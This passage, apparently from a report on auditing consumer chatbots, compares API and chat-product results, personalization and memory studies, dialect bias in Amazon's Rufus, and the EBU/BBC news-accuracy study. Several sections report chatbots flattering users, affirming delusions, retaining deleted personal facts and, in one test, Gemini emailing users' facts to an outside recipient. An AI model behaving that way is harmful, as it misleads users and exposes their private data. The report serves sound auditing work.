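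An auditor should worry more about how much the gap between the API and the chat product varied. On a set of school science questions, the two gave nearly the same results. The largest gap, 28.4 points, came from Claude Haiku 4.5 on the flattery test, which uses pairs of posts based on a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Each pair has one post whose author the forum judged not at fault and a rewritten version in which the author is at fault. A chatbot that sides with the author both times is telling people what they want to hear. Claude Haiku did this on about 27 percent of pairs through the API and 56 percent in the chat product, so an audit through the API would have reported about half the rate that users encountered.

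Gemini 3 Flash Fast had a gap of 19.0 points on the same test. GPT 5.4 Thinking also had a 19.0-point gap, but on a test of choosing which of two candidates fits a blank in a sentence, where its score fell from 94 percent to 75. The gaps on the nine benchmarks average about 3.5 points, but 2.4 without the flattery test. GPT 5.3 Instant, however, did slightly better in the chat product on three of the nine tests, including the flattery test.

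Answers in the chat products were also less stable. Test-retest agreement on whether an answer was right was 96.9 percent through the APIs and 94.8 percent in the chat products. The chat products therefore had about two-thirds more disagreements, 5.2 per hundred pairs of runs compared with 3.1. GPT 5.4 Thinking had the widest gap, with 96.5 percent agreement through the API and 90.9 percent in the chat product. Someone who uses API runs to decide how many times to repeat a test will therefore plan too few repeats for the chat product.

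Wang and colleagues also ranked the seven chatbots on each benchmark, once through the API and once through the chat product, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average across benchmarks was 0.52. On the bias test, for example, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5) but lower in the chat product (90.8 to 93.9).

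Some of that shuffling would happen anyway, because tiny differences can reorder chatbots whose scores are close together. On a general-knowledge test where all seven scored between about 92 and 96 percent, the correlation was 0.11. On the expert-knowledge test, where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 percent, it was 0.96. Comparing these figures with the correlation between two separate batches of API runs would show how much the route itself contributes.

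Wang and colleagues also write that changing routes can hurt results as much as downgrading a full model version. I don't think their numbers support that wording.

The cited 4.5-point difference between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant doesn't show which model scored higher. GPT 5.4 Instant, the newer model, scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks, so a downgrade to GPT 5.3 Instant would have raised most of the scores.

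### Why copying the product's settings did not help

If the gap came from the hidden system prompt, an auditor could paste the prompt into the API and carry on. Wang and colleagues tried this for five of the seven chatbots, using the copies that circulate online. Stability did move toward the product: agreement fell from 97.2 to 95.4 percent, close to the chat products' 94.8. Accuracy did not follow. The prompts changed many scores, but not reliably in the right direction, as these examples show:

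| Chatbot and test | API (%) | API with circulated prompt (%) | Chat product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, flattery | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, flattery | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, flattery | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, filling the blank | 94.0 | 92.6 | 75.0 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, completing a scenario | 88.3 | 63.0 | 91.3 |

In the top row, adding the system prompt brings the API result close to the chat product's. For Gemini it moves the result too far, for Claude Opus it moves it in the wrong direction, and in the last row it widens the gap from 3 points to 28. Wang and colleagues report an average gap, ignoring direction, of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. Averaging the 45 pairs of results in their appendix gives lower figures, 3.8 and 4.2, but again shows no benefit from the prompts. The real system prompts may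 differ from the circulated copies and could still explain more of the gap than this test suggests.

Changing the API's settings had even less effect. The researchers varied the temperature and a related control on random word choice for four models on two benchmarks, and accuracy never changed significantly. Changing how much the models could reason made a significant difference in one of eight comparisons, by 2.2 points. However, neither benchmark was among those with the largest gaps, and these results don't rule out that settings play a part in Claude Haiku's flattery.

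A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the chat product and the API may run different models. Wang and colleagues could only match each product to the closest name in the company's API documentation. The finding still matters to auditors, who have no better way to match products to models.

### Long conversations, and an API that changed within two months

Benchmarks consist of single questions, but some of the most serious complaints about chatbots concern conversations that last for hours. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's website with the API on conversations in which a user drifts into delusion or conspiracy theories. They used 14 opening messages, such as one from a sleepless user who believes elevators respond to his thoughts. A language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns. Research assistants pasted its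 messages into the website by hand and copied the replies back, while a program ran the same setup through the API. Testing GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ways produced 56 conversations.

Two assistants marked each reply for bad behavior, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and good behavior, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. They also rated the strength of each instance. GPT-4o scored 12.7 for bad behavior through the API and 7.4 on the website, where it referred users to help about 40 times as much. GPT-5 scored slightly higher for bad behavior on the website (2.26) than through the API (1.95), but with 14 conversations on each side, a difference that small could easily be chance.

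OpenAI describes the API models in this test as the ones behind ChatGPT, but Kirgis and colleagues mention one reason the API and ChatGPT might still behave differently. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model, and nothing suggests that the API does the same. That would fit GPT-4o's milder behavior on the website, but the study can't confirm it.

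The comparison has weaknesses. The two assistants agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the individual behaviors. Kimi K2 also reacted to the chatbot's replies, so the conversations on the two routes soon diverged. Still, the study and the Stanford results together show that auditors can't apply a standard correction to API results, because the API made GPT-4o look worse than the chat product did and made Claude Haiku look better.

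Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results with an August test of the same 14 openings. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behavior as good. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model name was the same. An API is easier to control than a website, but a name ending in "latest" doesn't guarantee a fixed model. Auditors who want to repeat a test should use a dated version if the company offers one.

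### Choosing a route

API testing is enough when the claim is about the API, such as what a developer gets or whether a company has changed the model or only the website around it. It is also reasonable for finding large differences in knowledge between models, since the expert-knowledge test ranked the chatbots almost identically through the API and the chat product. Some experiments need controls that no chat product offers. For example, *The New York Times* used an API to run Grok under different system prompts.

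Auditors need to test the chat product itself when their claim is about what ordinary users receive and the company's added layers could plausibly change it. This applies to refusals, flattery, long emotional conversations and anything that depends on memory or the product's own web search. It also applies to close rankings, because a two-point lead through the API is poor evidence that one chatbot will do better than another for ordinary users.

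Comparing results from the chat product and the API can be useful. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tried to get harmful content from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both ways and treated the difference as a measure of the safety that the consumer product adds. Meta AI had no public API at the time, so the researchers could test only the product.

Most auditors will need to use both the API and the product because their money and time are limited. At Wang and colleagues' pace, asking one chatbot 1,000 questions five times each takes about 100 hours, and a company's terms of service may forbid the automation. It makes sense to try thousands of prompts through the API first and then repeat a few hundred in the product. These should be a random sample of all the prompts, because an auditor who rechecks only the API's failures will catch some false alarms but miss any fault that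 appears only in the product.

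## Real users, simulated users and the effect of who is asking

Researchers who compared chat products with APIs switched off memory to make the comparison fair, and this kept personalization out of the results. Auditors who want to measure the effect of personalization need real or simulated users.

### Eight hundred people and thirteen prompts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, did both. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted each prompt into a new chat and copied the answer into a survey. The researchers limited the survey to 13 prompts because people in a pilot test had abandoned longer ones.

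Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, for things like films, restaurants and credit cards. Two were college medicine questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. The last two came from ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgment, and one asked whether it is acceptable to skip a walk with a friend who always makes you clean up after his dog. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly sent the same prompts through the APIs to the models the participants had used, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

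When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, 93 percent of the API's lists included Tesla and 91 percent included Patagonia. In real users' chats, the figures were 35 and 37 percent.

The answers real users received varied more on all nine recommendation questions, by each of three measures. The first two are the number of different items suggested and how often the five most popular ones appeared. The third is entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each item's share of all suggestions. If 100 answers all list the same five companies, each company has a share of one fifth and the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. If the 100 answers list five companies each with no repeats, the entropy is ln 500, or 6.21.

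The users between them received all four possible answers to one of the medical questions. However, Wang, Ho and Koyejo had picked questions on which the API's answers already varied, so this result doesn't show how often a chatbot gives different people different facts.

### Three ways to invent a user

The researchers also tried to reproduce the variety of the real users through the API by adding text to the prompt that stood in for a person.

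In the chat-history version, a program put a randomly chosen conversation before the question. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT, and each had more than four turns. A question about dinner might therefore follow a long exchange about computer code.

The retrieved-history version used a relevant conversation instead. Software converted 478,000 English WildChat conversations into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each prompt, it picked the 100 closest conversations, each serving as one user's history. Some real products may work roughly this way, searching a user's old chats for anything relevant to the new question.

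The written-profile version described the user with a one-line description, such as a mayor who wants better public health services in the village, and five sentences such as "I'm retired. I have eight grandchildren." The program combined these at random, so a profile could describe the same person as both a serving mayor and a retiree.

Written profiles came closest to the real users, but they tended to produce even more varied recommendations than real accounts did. Both kinds of history produced too little variation. On the medical question where real users received all four answers, only the profiles produced a similar range, and they still led to the right answer more often than real accounts did. One likely reason the profiles produced too much variation is that the model receives information about who is asking every time, while a real user's memory may contain nothing relevant or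 be empty.

Answers to a hundred invented users, such as mayors and grandparents, could name as many different companies as answers to a hundred real users without naming the same ones. Anyone who uses invented profiles to estimate how often people see a particular answer would first have to compare the results with real chats.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo also gave ten simulated users 514 MMLU questions each. Gemini scored lower with the added histories or profiles than in any plain API run. On 23 percent of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with the simulated chat histories that it had not given in ten plain runs. Some of that is probably chance. A wrong answer with a 5 percent probability has a 24 percent chance of being absent from ten runs and then appearing in the next ten. A second batch of plain runs would show how much of the 23 percent is due to the histories.

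Both models are now old, but other models have the problem too. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tested 13 models with simulated profiles and memories, and found that adding these details consistently made flattery and irrelevant personal references worse.

### What the 800 users' answers cannot separate

The drop from 93 to 35 percent is far too large to be due to chance, but memory is only one possible cause. The real users also used the chat product rather than the API, and the two can answer differently even without memory. A third group, using fresh accounts on the chat product with memory switched off, would have separated the effect of the product from the effect of the person.

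Location is another possibility. The researchers asked participants whether the recommended restaurants existed near them, but they couldn't tell from a "yes" whether the chatbot had used a saved fact or the participant's IP address. This matters a lot for restaurants and probably little for Tesla.

Each participant also asked each question only once, so the results can't distinguish between 35 percent of users getting Tesla every time and every user getting it about a third of the time. Only the first would mean that the chatbot treats people differently. Having each participant ask each question five times would have helped, but would have made the survey even longer.

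Copying errors are a smaller problem. The researchers checked 50 links to participants' chats. Fifteen did not work, and three led to a different question. Of the other 32, four contained earlier conversation, against the instructions, and one had a substantively wrong response. Even if all eight flawed cases among the 35 working links had left Tesla out, the rate would have fallen only from 93 to about 72 percent.

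It is also unclear whom the 800 represent. Another 806 people started the survey and didn't finish, some because they were reluctant to log in and others because the chatbot was slow. Participants in the ChatGPT survey were told to switch memory on and invited to fill in their custom instructions, which may have made their accounts more personalized than usual. Asking people to inspect their saved memories may also affect later rounds of an audit. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people using ChatGPT for software work, some participants said they might become more selective about what they shared.

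The study still gives auditors good reason not to present the recommendations the API gives most often as what most users see. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from personalization.

Researchers can get closer to real histories by asking people to donate them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained copies of their data under European data protection law. The files contained 2,050 memory entries, and for 96 percent of them the researchers found no request from the user to save anything. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95 percent, for 7,051 memory updates.

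Dash and colleagues found that about 28 percent of the memory entries they examined contained personal data as the law defines it, and that 35 percent of participants had health information in memory. Donated records show what ChatGPT stored about real people, but not how the entries changed its answers. They also expose far more of a person's life than 13 pasted replies do.

### The same question in different kinds of English

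Harvey and colleagues audited Amazon's Rufus using one new Amazon account throughout and varying the language of their questions. They cleared the chat after every question. The questions came from Amazon's own examples of what shoppers ask, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean.

The researchers used a program called Multi-VALUE to rewrite each question in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, based on a catalog of grammatical features that linguists had compiled. They also kept the standard American version. They then made four variants of each version: one with normal spelling, one in lowercase, one in lowercase without punctuation, and one in lowercase without punctuation and with typos. They typed the resulting 720 prompts into the mobile app by hand, entering each only once because repeated prompts had consistently produced the same response.

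Rufus gave wrong answers significantly more often to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard English. It also asked for clarification or said it lacked information more often for questions in Indian or Singaporean English.

Many of Rufus's errors came from questions that left out "is", as African American and Singaporean English often do. Rufus got 6 of 108 product questions wrong (6 percent) when they included the verb, and 25 of 36 (69 percent) when they omitted it. When asked "This jacket machine washable?", it searched for other jackets instead of reading the washing instructions on the page.

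This is the clearest result of any audit in this section because it points to something Amazon could fix, but it rests on few sentences. The counts are consistent with six product questions, each in six dialects and four variants, so the 36 prompts are probably versions of a handful of sentences. One published example also changes "this jacket" to "this here jacket", so the pair differs in more than the verb. Deleting only "is" from a few dozen new questions would be an easy way to confirm the finding.

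Comparisons between whole dialects are less certain. The catalog lists 76 features for Appalachian English and 32 for Chicano English, so the program changed questions much more for some dialects than for others. Many Chicano English questions were identical to the standard ones, while some Appalachian English questions changed so much that the researchers discarded and regenerated them. Harvey and colleagues describe their result as bias against text in a dialect, because no speakers of the dialects wrote the questions. They would have preferred real speakers, who cost more to recruit and would also bring their own vocabulary.

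To see whether an API could replace typing questions into Rufus by hand, the researchers built an imitation of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and a system prompt posted online. The imitation matched Rufus more than 90 percent of the time on whether to express uncertainty. But it had no access to Amazon's product pages, so they couldn't use it to check the wrong answers, which were their main finding.

### Planting facts to test a chatbot's memory

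An auditor who invents a user knows everything the user has told the chatbot. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) used this in *FORGETMENOT* to test what five chatbots retain. They created two fictional people with 83 personal facts each, ranging from blood type and mother's maiden name to bankruptcy and drug use. They chose rare but plausible values, so a chatbot that later produced one had probably stored it. Security researchers call such planted values canaries.

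In June and July 2026, a program used free accounts to reveal the facts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. In the ordinary version, the user mentioned the facts in passing while getting help with something like an email, and never asked the chatbot to remember them. In a second version, the user pasted in a document that contained phrases such as "remember this", then asked the chatbot to summarize or rewrite it.

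The researchers looked for the facts on the page where users can view saved memories. They also asked the chatbots what they remembered, first in general and then about each fact. They tried indirect approaches too, such as giving the chatbot a task that required the fact or claiming to be in a hurry. They repeated the whole test after deleting the chats, and again 48 hours after deleting everything they could.

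With the chats deleted but saved memories intact, these were the results:

| Chatbot | Facts found after ordinary chats (%) | Facts found after pasted "remember" text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7 | 84.3 |
| Copilot | 39.8 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 33.7 | 44.6 |
| Claude | 31.3 | 47.0 |

After ordinary chats, ChatGPT's memory page showed only about 40 percent of the facts, half as many as the researchers found in total. Claude's page showed as many facts as the researchers found by asking specific questions. After full deletion, ChatGPT still gave the correct fact in 26.7 percent of its answers to direct questions, compared with 0.6 percent for Claude and zero for Gemini. One of the facts ChatGPT still gave was a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis. In a separate test in which Gemini could send email, it passed 59 of the 83 facts to an outside recipient at least once, although the user hadn't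 mentioned them in that conversation.

Jarin and colleagues attribute the gap between ChatGPT's memory page and its answers to hidden storage. Their deletion test suggests another explanation for part of the gap. If deleted information can still influence answers, some of the facts missing from the page may have come from old chats the researchers thought they had removed. Users have reason to complain either way, but each problem would need a different fix from the company.

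Guessing could also inflate the numbers. A chatbot is unlikely to guess that a user has ulcerative colitis, but it might correctly guess their relationship status. Asking the same questions from an account that had never shared those facts would show how often the chatbot guesses correctly.

After full deletion, Copilot gave correct facts in 23.8 percent of direct answers on accounts with ordinary chats, but in only 1.9 percent on accounts with pasted text, even though those accounts had stored more. The tests used only two fictional people, so it's hard to tell whether deletion worked inconsistently or Microsoft changed something between the tests.

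The method only works on products that allow automated accounts. The researchers dropped Grok because its bot detection kept interrupting them, so a company can escape this kind of audit by blocking such accounts. But no real person had to reveal a miscarriage or a criminal record for the test.

### Letting an AI agent play the user

Jarin and colleagues used conversations generated in advance. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues had a language model decide what each simulated user would do next. They tested the feed of the social network X but propose the method for personalized systems generally.

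The researchers wrote 14 personas from US census data and a survey-based classification of political views, and ran 80 accounts for each persona in November 2024. GPT-4o read every post in the feed and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Twenty of each persona's accounts served as a baseline. In three other groups of 20, the researchers changed the account's age, apparent gender or location but kept GPT-4o's instructions the same.

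This lets them estimate

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π],

where Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, s₀ and s₁ are two values of a signal such as age, and π is the user's way of behaving. In words, Δ is the average difference that the signal makes when the behavior rules are the same. A study of real people can't easily measure this, because 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds also click on different things.

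Toxic posts made up a 39 percent larger share of X's algorithmic feed than of its chronological one. Changing age, gender or location had little consistent effect across all the personas, and none of the 18 average effects was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the usual 5 percent level, about twice as many as chance would produce. Joint tests support the conclusion that X responds to age, gender and location differently for different users, but they don't identify which of the 26 effects are real.

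This scale would be hard to match with real people. Eight ten-minute sessions a day on 1,120 accounts for 24 days take about 36,000 hours, which would cost some $430,000 at the $12 an hour that Wang, Ho and Koyejo paid. But platforms may suspend or temporarily lock invented accounts at any time, and running them may break the terms of service.

Applying the method to a chatbot would take some care, because a chatbot user writes sentences that may reveal age or background, whereas an agent on X picks from four actions. To isolate one signal, an auditor would have to keep the typed messages identical and change only the saved memory, the account name or the location. The agents would then lose their main advantage over a script, which is that they can respond freely to what the chatbot says.

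An agent can also cause the failure it is looking for. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) used GPT-5 Mini to test, through an API, whether GPT-5 Chat followed 65 custom instructions that real users had posted on Reddit. The agent flagged at least one violation for 85 percent of the instructions, but only 22 percent of the flagged conversations were confirmed by both human reviewers. In one case, the instruction called for Australian spelling, but the agent told the model to reproduce American spellings and then flagged the model for using them.

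Model graders are similarly weak at judging whether personalization helped anyone. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four models on predicting which parts of personalized research reports real users had disliked. None did better than always guessing the more common answer.

### Choosing who asks

| Design | Cost | Realism | Privacy | Causal clarity | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
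| Recruited users | High per answer | Real accounts, artificial questions | Participants share answers and perhaps memories | Low | How much do answers vary among users? |
| Donated records | Moderate, with much sorting | Real conversations | Researchers receive private chats | Low | What has the product stored about people? |
| Matched pairs | Low | Depends on the wording | No personal data needed | High, if only one feature changes | Does this feature of the question change the answer? |
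| Planted facts | About 400 hours of automated chats for five products | Real products, invented lives | No real person's secrets | High for rare facts | What does the product retain and disclose? |
| AI agents | High to set up, low per action | Flexible, but possibly unlike people | No participants needed | High, if behavior stays fixed | How does the system respond to one signal? |

None of these studies tested whether a single saved fact changes an answer that matters, such as what our voter in Rotterdam learns about voting by post. An auditor could test this by combining planted facts with matched pairs. The auditor would open two new accounts in the same city and save a note on one of them that the user plans to move to Canada. They would then ask each account the voting question 50 times over the same days, deleting each chat afterwards so that it doesn't affect later answers. If 20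 of the 50 answers on the Canada account focused on voting from abroad, against 5 on the other, chance alone would produce a gap that wide in only about one in a thousand such tests. The company might still have sent the two accounts to different models, so the auditor should move the note to the other account halfway through.

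## Journalists grading news answers: the EBU and BBC study

Grading is the slowest part of most chatbot audits, and news answers need graders who know the story. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had 271 journalists grade 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that the journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers.

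### Thirty questions in fourteen languages

The study involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. The organizers took 30 questions from their audiences' searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Four broadcasters asked them in English and the others translated them. Yle in Finland ran the test in Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of questions in 14 languages.

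Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, staff put each question to the free version of each assistant in a new chat with default settings. The study lost 51 of a possible 2,760 answers (23 × 30 × 4) to refusals, failed attempts and unavailable graders. Some broadcasters also asked local questions, but the 45 percent figure excludes the 353 answers to these.

The journalists weren't told which assistant had written an answer. They rated each answer on five criteria, choosing from no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. They judged each answer by the facts as they stood on the day it was given.

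The EBU's counts give these shares of answers with significant issues:

| Criterion | All (%) | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the below | 45 | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 |
| Sourcing | 31 | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 |
| Accuracy, apart from quotes | 17 | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Accuracy of direct quotes | 12 | 11 | 4 | 20 | 11 |
| Missing context | 14 | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 |
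| Opinion presented as fact | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Opinions added to the broadcaster's reporting | 6 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 |

The row on quotes covers only the 1,053 answers that contained quotes, and the last row covers only the 2,221 that referred to the broadcaster's own content. The EBU treats the two accuracy rows as one criterion, on which 20 percent of all answers had a significant issue. Overall, 81 percent of answers had an issue of some kind, significant or minor.

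Some errors were obvious, such as Copilot telling the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on April 21. Others took expertise to spot. ChatGPT told Belgium's VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. According to the source it cited, scientists had examined only 29 of the 219 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. In a milder case, NOS objected to ChatGPT calling steps against climate change "positive" because the word expresses a value judgment.

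### How much of the 45 percent comes from Gemini's links

Gemini produced 483 of the 848 answers with significant sourcing issues. Without Gemini, the share of answers with at least one significant issue of any kind drops from 45 percent to about 34 percent. But apart from quotes, Gemini had the fewest significant accuracy problems of the four assistants.

Gemini's sourcing had two main problems. In 42 percent of its answers, it gave no link to a specific page, which the study counted as a significant sourcing issue regardless of the rest of the answer. In 54 percent, it credited a named outlet, as in "according to Radio France", without a link that backed this up. No other assistant did this in more than 4 percent of its answers.

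The test itself may have encouraged this. Every question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how assistants treated their journalism. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed the instruction only superficially, naming the broadcaster as its source without linking to anything that supported the claim. Few ordinary users type such an instruction, so they may see this behavior less often. A simple matched-pair test, with half the questions including the instruction and half omitting it, would show how many sourcing problems the instruction had caused.

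The full headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says that assistants misrepresent news 45 percent of the time. This overstates the finding, because the 45 percent includes accurate answers with no links and answers that leave out important background. The figure that fits the headline is 15 percent, which is still a lot. It is the share of answers referring to a broadcaster's own content that misrepresented that content through a significant inaccuracy.

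### Easier than real use in some ways, harder in others

The organizers chose questions on which the most broadcasters had published something the assistants could use, and they didn't use leading prompts or look for difficult questions. They also had to settle the list early, which left fewer of the fast-moving stories that assistants are known to struggle with. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their sites, but they lifted the blocks for the test and restored them afterwards. All of this probably made the assistants look better than they would to someone asking about this morning's news.

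The graders were judging how the assistants had used work by the graders' own employers, which helped them spot errors. A journalist at Sweden's SVT, for example, knows that Gemini was wrong to claim SVT had taken a position against Viktor Orbán. But broadcasters also compete with chatbots for readers and were calling for regulation, and CBC/Radio-Canada was suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names protects against graders favoring one assistant over another, but not against their being hard on AI answers in general. The organizers could have checked for that by mixing in some answers written by people, or by having another country's broadcaster regrade a sample.

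Each broadcaster also asked each assistant each question only once. Every question therefore has 23 answers per assistant, but these vary because of the language, the broadcaster named and nondeterminism. As an example of "different facts for different users", the EBU reports that ChatGPT in Canada described Trump's trade war as aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity in Belgium said it was aimed mainly at the European Union. The assistant, language, country and instruction all differed, so any of them could be the reason.

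### Would two journalists have given the same rating?

The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26 percent in one broadcaster's set to 67 percent in another's. Each journalist graded only about 11 answers. Assistants may be worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may have graded more strictly. The EBU acknowledges both explanations and warns against comparing countries.

To keep the grading consistent, the organizers gave journalists written and video briefings, with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. Project teams at each broadcaster then checked every significant issue for evidence and correct classification, and the central team checked them again. The EBU doesn't report how often two graders agreed. Its detailed check covered the issues that journalists had flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't find errors that a grader missed.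 If anything, this check would have lowered the 45 percent figure.

A simple percentage of agreement would not have been enough. Two people who each flag 45 percent of answers at random will agree about half the time. Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two graders who each flagged 45 percent of answers at random would be expected to disagree on 2 × 0.45 × 0.55, or 49.5 percent, of them. If two real graders with the same flagging rate disagreed on 10 percent of answers, alpha would be 1 − 0.10/0.495, or about 0.80. The study could have reported alpha if a second journalist had graded a few hundred answers.

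### Why 2,709 answers are worth about 500

The usual formula gives the 45 percent a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 2,709), or 1.9 percentage points. The formula assumes 2,709 independent observations, but the answers came from only 30 questions. If a question is confusing, most of its roughly 90 answers are likely to be worse. In the extreme case, where all answers to a question got the same rating, the study would effectively have only 30 independent observations and a margin of about 18 points.

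The truth lies somewhere in between, and it depends on the within-question correlation, ρ. This is 0 if knowing the rating of one answer reveals nothing about other answers to the same question, and 1 if it reveals them completely. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers per question. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 90 and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.05, or 5.45. The 2,709 answers are then worth about 500 independent ones, and the margin grows from about 2 points to about 4.

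The assumed ρ of 0.05 is consistent with the rates the EBU published. Excluding sourcing issues, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant issues, as did 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The EBU lists only the six highest and six lowest rates, so the rates for the other 18 questions must lie between 18 and 38 percent. Whatever their exact values, ρ is between roughly 0.03 and 0.07, which puts the margin between about 3.6 and 5 points.

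Recruiting more broadcasters would have helped little. As the number of answers per question grows, the effective sample approaches a limit of 30/ρ, which is 600 here. Spreading the same roughly 2,700 answers over 60 questions would have raised the effective sample to about 840.

The answers are also clustered by broadcaster, as the range from 26 to 67 percent suggests. If the broadcasters' rates roughly follow a bell curve, allowing for both kinds of clustering brings the margin of error to around 6 points. That margin covers only chance in the choice of questions and newsrooms, not strict grading or the effect of asking for a broadcaster's own sources.

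Anyone who has the individual ratings can calculate a clustered standard error directly instead of assuming a value for ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to do this by checking whether answers in the same group tend to fall on the same side of the average. But according to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), clustered errors come out too small when there are few groups, and many AI benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources.

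Clustering matters less for comparing the assistants, because all four got the same questions and a hard question tends to make them all do worse. The gap between Gemini's 76 percent and Copilot's 37 percent is far larger than any plausible margin of error.

### Better than last time, or a different test?

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with significant issues fell from 51 percent of 362 in that test to 37 percent of 237 in the joint study. A drop that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the questions had changed and included fewer developing stories. The BBC had also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to free ones, which would more likely have worsened the second result than improved it. Accuracy improved for Gemini and Copilot but not for ChatGPT and Perplexity.

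When the EBU published the international study, it was looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis. No newer round appears to have come out, and the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures at a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The 45 percent figure describes products from mid-2025, when free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash.

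### The Tow Center's questions with one right answer

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism avoided most of the grading problem by asking questions whose answers they already knew. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes their test of eight AI search tools in February 2025. They randomly chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and picked an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to each tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

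The tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37 percent wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94 percent. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and hedged only 15 times. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Grok 3 gave 200 citations, and 154 of them led to error pages.

Whether a link works does not depend on a grader's views on balance or context. Clustering is still a problem, but a milder one. Each tool's 200 answers came from 20 publishers, ten per publisher. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 105 independent answers. The margin of error on Perplexity's 37 percent then grows from about 7 points to 9, which is still much smaller than the gap between Perplexity and Grok 3.

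The test measures something much narrower than the EBU's. Hardly anyone pastes a paragraph into a chatbot to find out where it came from, and a tool could fail at this while summarizing the news correctly. The researchers kept only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search found the original among its first three results. This ensured that the task was possible, but it also guaranteed Google a perfect score, so the test can't show how much worse the AI tools are than Google on excerpts in general. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, but the researchers reasonably expected a tool to report that it couldn't find an article. As Columbia Journalism Review acknowledges, each query ran only once, and a second run would probably have given different answers.

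### Letting a model do the grading

Some of the EBU's journalists reported needing several hours to check a single answer. Even at one hour each, grading all 3,062 answers would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. An AI judge, a language model with instructions for grading answers, makes it practical to grade thousands every month, but the auditor then has to worry about the judge's errors as well as the chatbot's.

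*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, which also ran the study of midterm election answers, checks its judges. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals helped write the standards. Other specialists independently marked a set of answers against those standards, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The developers adjusted each judge's instructions until its marks were close to the experts'. They then tested it on new examples, because a judge can match the experts on the examples used to tune it and still do badly on others.

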